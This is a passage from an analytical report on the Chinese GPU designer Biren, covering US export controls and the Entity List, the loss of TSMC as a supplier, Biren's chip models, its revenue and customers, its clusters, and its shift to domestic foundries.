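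SemiAnalysis dismissed the first Bloomberg story as false and complained that the second also relied on a single source. But the two stories are compatible if the first describes how Biren read the rule and the second describes what TSMC did while it was still unsure. The Financial Times also reported the suspension in November and gave the same explanation, that TSMC did not know whether the chips complied.

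Taiwanese media reported on 27 October that Biren was preparing to dismiss a third of its staff, according to Trivium China's *Biren massive layoff?* (2022). The headline of Tom's Hardware's *China's Largest GPU Developer Slashes Headcount Due to U.S. Sanctions* treats the cuts as fact, but the article describes a plan and traces it to unnamed sources in one Taiwanese outlet. Biren's later accounts are a weak check on these reports. According to its prospectus, research and development spending fell by 13 per cent in 2023, from RMB 1,018 million to RMB 886 million, and administrative expenses rose by 9 per cent. This would be a small saving for a company that had lost a third of its staff. The layoffs could have been smaller than reported, but research spending includes much besides salaries, so other costs could also have risen.

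There is no known report of TSMC resuming production for Biren, though the rules would have allowed it for the next twelve months, at least for the BR104. Later articles tend to date the loss of TSMC to 2023. The Standard's *China AI chip firm Biren to launch Hong Kong IPO*, for example, attributes it to the Entity List and doesn't mention the earlier halt. It is therefore unclear whether TSMC delivered anything between the halt and the listing.

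### October 2023: a new limit and the Entity List

On 17 October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) ended the argument about links by dropping the transfer rate as a condition. From November of that year, the rule covered any chip with a processing performance of at least 4,800. It also covered chips from 1,600 upwards if their performance density, the processing performance divided by the area of the dies in square millimetres, was at least 5.92.

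Both of Biren's chips are far above the first limit. The density test adds nothing in their case, but they would meet it easily:

BR100: 16,384 ÷ 1,074 mm² ≈ 15.3

BR104: 8,192 ÷ 537 mm² ≈ 15.3

The A100 has a total processing performance of 4,992 and a die area of 826 mm², which gives a performance density of about 6.0. Cutting BLinks no longer avoided the licence requirement, and the dispute over packages and dies no longer mattered much, because a single tile was already over the limit. The BR104, which the 2022 rule probably did not cover, now needed a licence too.

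The same day, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Biren companies to the Entity List, its list of organisations that may not receive controlled items without a licence. BIS's *Entity List Additions* (2023) names 13 entities, including Biren companies in Beijing, Guangzhou and Hangzhou. The 13 are two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, according to *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule*, a summary by the law firm Hughes Hubbard. BIS requires a licence to supply the listed companies with any item subject to US export law, and it presumes that it will refuse applications.

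Biren's listing carries a "Footnote 4" designation, which BIS created in the October 2022 rule and applied at first to 28 organisations, including China's national supercomputer centres, but not to Biren. The designation extends the licence requirement to foreign-made goods, on which a listing otherwise often has little effect. It covers goods that are the direct product of specified US technology or come from plants that depend on it, whenever the supplier knows that a listed company is a party to the deal. According to Hughes Hubbard, a foundry therefore needs a BIS licence before it may send the chips it makes to such a company or to anyone acting for it.

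The new limits of October 2023 apply to any chip that is fast enough, whoever ordered it, while the Footnote 4 measure from the same month depends on who the customer is, whatever the chip's performance. After the listing, TSMC would have needed a licence to supply Biren even with a chip far weaker than the BR104. According to Tom's Hardware's *Blacklisted Chinese AI GPU champ Biren preps for IPO at $2.19B valuation*, makers of chip-design software would also need a licence for new designs, and Biren's later chips are allegedly not made by TSMC.

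### The special loss of 2023

Biren's December 2025 prospectus lists among its main risks that certain group entities have been on the BIS Entity List since 17 October 2023, which limits their ability to obtain certain goods, software and technology. The prospectus also records a "special loss on certain assets" of RMB 108.7 million in 2023, with no such item in 2022 or 2024.

Tom's Hardware's *Biren kicks off Hong Kong IPO* connects the two, reporting that the listing contributed to "a 108.7 million yuan loss that year". This wording could mislead, because Biren's total loss for 2023 was RMB 1,744 million. The special item made up about 9 per cent of the operating loss of RMB 1,145 million. Without it, the operating loss would have fallen by about 9 per cent from 2022 instead of rising by 1 per cent.

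The income statement gives no cause for the item and does not identify the assets. The timing fits the Entity List, since a company that suddenly loses its suppliers may have to write off advance payments, stock or tools it can no longer use. But the TSMC halt of 2022 could have led to the same kind of write-off a year later. The connection with the listing is plausible, but only the press account states it directly.

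### Access since then

Biren's wording, "certain entities", matters because a listing does not automatically extend to a company's subsidiaries. In September 2025 BIS moved to change this with the Affiliates Rule. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025) explains that the rule extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 per cent owned by listed entities. It would therefore cover any unlisted Biren subsidiary in which the listed companies hold at least half.

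The Affiliates Rule applied for only six weeks. After trade talks with China, BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027, so the rule is not in force as of December 2026. The listing of the Biren companies named in 2023 does not depend on the rule.

In November 2024, TSMC also told Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese customers that it would stop making their most advanced chips, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Further Chip Restrictions on China*. US rules also require foundries to presume that certain advanced chips exceed the performance limits unless they can show otherwise. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a rule in effect since 19 November 2026 narrows the ways to overcome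 that presumption for designers without US approval. In 2022, TSMC could at least have concluded for itself that the BR104 was under the limit. Today it would have to start by presuming that a Chinese designer's comparable chip was over the limit, and Biren would also need a licence.

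## What Biren sold and where it was deployed

Biren's prospectus of 22 December 2025 lists its chip sales by model but includes neither the BR100 nor the BR104. Biren sold no chips in 2022, when its only revenue was RMB 0.5 million in agency fees. Byrne and Demler reported that lead customers had BR104s in August 2022. If so, Biren booked no sales from those chips that year.

The prospectus lists three other chips. The BR106, for data centres, went into mass production in January 2023. The BR110, a smaller chip for running trained models in data centres or in equipment such as robots, followed in October 2024. The BR166 puts two BR106 dies in one package. Biren had sold none by the end of June 2025, and the first versions entered mass production that August. Each chip comes in several versions, marked by a letter after the number. For example, the 106M is an air-cooled server module, and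 the 106C is a low-power card for running trained models.

### How the BR106 relates to the BR104

The chips on sale closely resemble those of 2022.

| | BR104 | Biren 106M | BR100 | Biren 166M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute dies | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Memory stacks | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Die-to-die link | – | – | 896 GB/s | 896 GB/s |
| Links to other GPUs | 192 GB/s | 192 GB/s | 512 GB/s | 576 GB/s |
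| Maximum power | 300 W | 300 W | 550 W | 550 W |

The one mismatch is the 576 GB/s in Biren's product table. That rate would take nine BLinks at 64 GB/s each, one more than the BR100 had. It also equals the combined rate of seven BLinks and the connection to the host computer, which was the BR100's transfer rate after Biren reduced its specification. The table doesn't show whether the figure includes the host connection.

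The dates are better evidence of a shared die than the matching figures, which could come from separate dies with a shared design. The prospectus lists only two tape-outs from 2021 and 2022, the BR106 (Biren's "first chip") in 2021 and the BR110 in 2022. The BR104 cards that ran in MLPerf in September 2022 are very unlikely to have contained the BR110, because Biren was still verifying that chip in 2023. Biren also claims the MLPerf results for its present product line, which it says launched commercially in August 2022, the month it unveiled the BR100. Unless the prospectus omits a tape-out, the BR104 used the BR106 die.

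This is still an inference. The product table doesn't list the BR106's die area, transistor count or peak speed, any of which would help to settle it. Recent BR106s may also differ from the first ones. Each foundry has its own design rules, so Biren would have had to redo at least the physical design to move production from TSMC to another foundry.

### Revenue, units and customers

The 2025 revenue and gross margin below come from Biren Technology's *Announcement of Annual Results for the Year Ended December 31, 2025*. The 2026 revenue and gross margin are unaudited and come from the company's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). The rest is from the prospectus, whose unit and customer figures stop at June 2025.

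| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, RMB million | 0.5 | 62.0 | 336.8 | 1,034.6 | 1,235.5 |
| Gross margin | – | 76.4% | 53.2% | 53.8% | 42.7% |
| BR106 chips sold | 0 | 590 | 9,344 | 2,216 (to June) | – |
| BR110 chips sold | 0 | 0 | 298 | 22 (to June) | – |
| Chip customers | 0 | 12 | 14 | 12 (to June) | – |
| Largest customer's share of revenue | 77.8% | 85.7% | 54.5% | 33.3% (to June) | – |

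In 2023 one buyer, listed as Customer D in the prospectus, paid RMB 53.2 million for a cluster of servers with custom software. The other eleven customers together spent less than RMB 9 million, mostly to try the product. Of the 14 customers in 2024, 13 were new, but Customer D and at least one other early buyer returned in the first half of 2025.

Revenue per chip fell from about RMB 105,000 in 2023 to RMB 35,000 in 2024 and RMB 26,000 in the first half of 2025. Biren's product mix changed over that period, so the drop doesn't reflect an equivalent cut in prices. Biren sold mainly complete servers and software in 2023 and mainly plug-in cards in 2024, and the entry-level 106C made up more of the total in early 2025. Biren attributes most of the fall in gross margin over the same period to this shift.

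Biren reports that its revenue grew by 1,998 per cent in the first half of 2026, but this is relative to an unusually weak first half of 2025. About 94 per cent of its 2025 revenue came in the second half, and revenue in the first half of 2026 was 27 per cent higher than in those six months. Gross margin, which Biren presents as improving, was well above the 31.9 per cent of a year earlier but below the 55 per cent of the preceding half. Customers were also slow to pay after the surge in sales in late 2025. At the end of that year they owed Biren RMB 532 million, of which it had collected 57 per cent by the time it announced its results.

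In its prospectus, Biren reported 24 binding orders worth RMB 821.8 million, more than twice its 2024 revenue. It also had framework agreements and sales contracts worth another RMB 1,240.7 million, though framework agreements are weaker evidence of future sales than binding orders. A large Chinese systems integrator signed a framework agreement worth about RMB 368 million in November 2023 and had placed firm orders for RMB 252 million by June 2025.

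The prospectus identifies the main customers only by letter and line of business. Many are technology service companies or integrators, so the buyer is often not the final user. Two of Biren's suppliers were also customers, but they accounted for only 4 per cent of revenue in 2023 and at most 0.5 per cent in 2024, far too little for circular sales to explain the growth.

Biren lost RMB 16.5 billion in 2025, but RMB 15.5 billion of this was an accounting charge on investors' rights to sell their shares back to the company. Those rights ended when Biren listed. Excluding that charge, share-based pay and listing costs, Biren lost RMB 874 million in 2025 and RMB 337 million in the first half of 2026.

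Biren listed in Hong Kong on 2 January 2026. It was the first Chinese GPU maker to list there, and its shares nearly doubled on the first day, according to Caixin's *Chinese AI Chipmaker Biren Skyrockets in Hong Kong Trading Debut* (2026). Biren received RMB 5.6 billion after costs and planned to spend 85 per cent of it on research and development. In July it raised another HK$7.04 billion by selling new shares at about HK$46 each after costs, up from a maximum of HK$19.60 in the original offer.

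### Clusters in use and systems on show

The best-documented installation is in Nanjing. In September 2024, Biren and a partner delivered a cluster of 1,024 Biren 106M modules, in 128 servers, to a telecommunications customer. The contract was worth RMB 180 million, or about RMB 176,000 per GPU, presumably including the servers, storage and network.

Biren reports that a thousand-card cluster kept a training job going for over 30 days and ran for over five days without a hardware or software failure. Training can continue after a failure because the software regularly saves its progress, and it can resume within five minutes for a model with around 100 billion parameters. Biren also claims 95 per cent linear scaling, meaning that the cluster reached 95 per cent of the speed it would have if exchanging data between GPUs took no time.

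The largest cluster for which Biren gives an exact size has 2,048 cards and uses a design called LightSphere X. Optical fibres connect the GPUs, and optical circuit switches route the light between them without converting it to an electrical signal. Biren says this cluster is at a "national-level computing platform" but doesn't name the platform or the city. On the GPU model, it says only that the design uses the BR10X series, which includes the BR106 and BR166.

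Biren Technology says LightSphere systems were in commercial use "at multi-thousand-card scale" by mid-2026. This could refer to the same cluster or to additional ones. The company also says the design raised training speed by over 30 per cent on mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each input, but it doesn't specify what it compared the design with.

Biren's descriptions of its other deployments are vaguer. Biren and its partners built a cluster in the Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei region for users in manufacturing, aerospace and electronics, but the announcement doesn't give its size, chip model or operator. Several unnamed AI developers have trained models on thousand-card Biren clusters. The chairman's report for 2025, published in April 2026, mentions several deliveries of "multi-thousand-card" scale, whereas the results announcement for the same year lists one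 cluster of 2,048 cards and several of about a thousand.

Biren also mentions clusters of 10,000 GPUs in its prospectus. It had sold 12,150 BR106s by June 2025, so one such cluster would have used most of them, and none of the installations it describes is close to that size. All these descriptions come from Biren, and they don't show how much of the time the GPUs are working.

Unlike the Nanjing cluster, the 1,024-GPU system that Biren showed in Shanghai in July 2026 is a "SuperPod", which links its GPUs closely enough for them to work almost like one very large processor. Biren announced versions with 16, 128 and 1,024 GPUs, all based on its next generation of chips, but reported no installations.

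The next generation, the BR20X, adds the low-precision FP8 and FP4 number formats, larger and faster memory, and a new version of BLink. Biren planned to launch it in 2026. In its results for the first half of the year, the company said its next-generation product was still moving toward launch and production.

### Who makes the chips now

According to its prospectus, Biren has bought nothing subject to US export law since the US added it to the Entity List in October 2023. It bought RMB 323.8 million of such items in 2022 and RMB 170.7 million in 2023. It now relies on five Chinese suppliers to make and package its chips and on others for design software, memory and servers. It also closed its US research operation, which had about 30 employees.

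In the business section of its prospectus, Biren attributes the special loss of 2023 to its Entity List designation, which confirms the link that Tom's Hardware drew. The loss covered stock, equipment, prepayments and intangible assets. Biren estimates that chips cost about 10 per cent more to make at its new suppliers, and it acknowledges that the industry considered these suppliers' technology less advanced than that of the old ones. Its remedies include using partly defective dies in cheaper products.

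Biren began mass production of the BR106 three months after TSMC reportedly stopped work in October 2022. Biren says it stopped buying chip manufacturing from its previous suppliers only after the October 2023 listing. This suggests that TSMC resumed deliveries or that Biren already had enough wafers. The supplier list does not show which, because it describes none of Biren's five largest suppliers in 2022 or 2023 as a foundry. The largest in both years was a chip design company that sold Biren "raw materials and design services". Such companies often order wafers from a foundry for their clients.

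Biren's old stock may have lasted for some time. At the end of 2023 it held inventories of RMB 173.5 million, slightly more than its cost of sales for 2024. US law allowed it to keep using what it had obtained before the listing. But stock from 2023 could not have covered sales in 2025, when the cost of sales tripled to RMB 477.6 million.

Huali Microelectronics in Shanghai, part of the Hua Hong group, is the only foundry that a press report connects with Biren's recent chips. One unnamed source told Reuters that Biren was using Huali's 7-nanometre line for a tape-out, according to Dawn's *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive*. A tape-out leads to a prototype rather than chips for sale. Huali was still preparing the line and aimed to produce a few thousand wafers a month by the end of the year. It may therefore make future Biren chips, but it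 is unlikely to have made those sold in 2024 and 2025.

The Reuters story dates from 16 March 2026. domain-b's *China’s No. 2 chipmaker prepares 7nm process as Beijing pushes semiconductor self-reliance* (2026) reports that Huali's line would make Hua Hong only the second Chinese foundry able to produce 7-nanometre logic chips, after Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC). If Biren's domestically made chips are still 7-nanometre designs, SMIC is the obvious candidate to be their manufacturer. But this is an inference from the short list of possible manufacturers, and Biren has not confirmed it.

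US law could still affect Biren whoever makes its chips, because the Footnote 4 designation can also apply to chips made in China. Biren relies on written declarations from its suppliers that their goods are not subject to US export law, and its American legal advisers consider its purchasing compliant.

### Why sales grew

Biren credits its products for its sales growth, and the timing gives this some support. Sales rose sharply in the second half of 2025, just as the BR166 became available. Since then, large internet companies have approved Biren as a supplier and begun taking deliveries in volume. These companies test hardware on their own programs before they buy, so their approval is stronger evidence than an award or a trial purchase. Biren also reports that customers moved entire training and inference operations to its chips without losing accuracy, but it does not name the customers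 or the chips they used before.

The other explanation is that Chinese buyers had fewer alternatives. Fortune's *AI chip designer Biren's shares surge 76% on debut in Hong Kong* (2026) describes Biren as one of four Chinese companies that could take over the market share left by NVIDIA's retreat. According to the prospectus, an unnamed American GPU company had 76.2 per cent of China's 2024 market for AI chips, and a Chinese company had another 18.2 per cent. The American company was founded in 1993 and is listed on NASDAQ, which fits NVIDIA. Biren's 2025 revenue was about 0.3 per cent of that year's forecast market of $50.4 billion, so even a small shift away from NVIDIA could have multiplied its sales.

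The second explanation probably accounts for more of the growth. The BR106 dates from 2021, and the BR166 doubles the number of dies without improving the die itself. In the prospectus, Biren describes its leading customers as companies "seeking domestic supply", and all its revenue up to June 2025 came from China.

Buyers may have chosen Biren over other Chinese makers partly because it could deliver. A shortage of NVIDIA chips doesn't explain that choice. Biren presents secure supply as an advantage over its competitors, and at the end of June 2026 it held RMB 1.2 billion in inventories and had paid another RMB 1.5 billion in advance for goods and services. Sales may have been weak in 2023 both because Biren changed suppliers and because buyers lacked interest in the chip.
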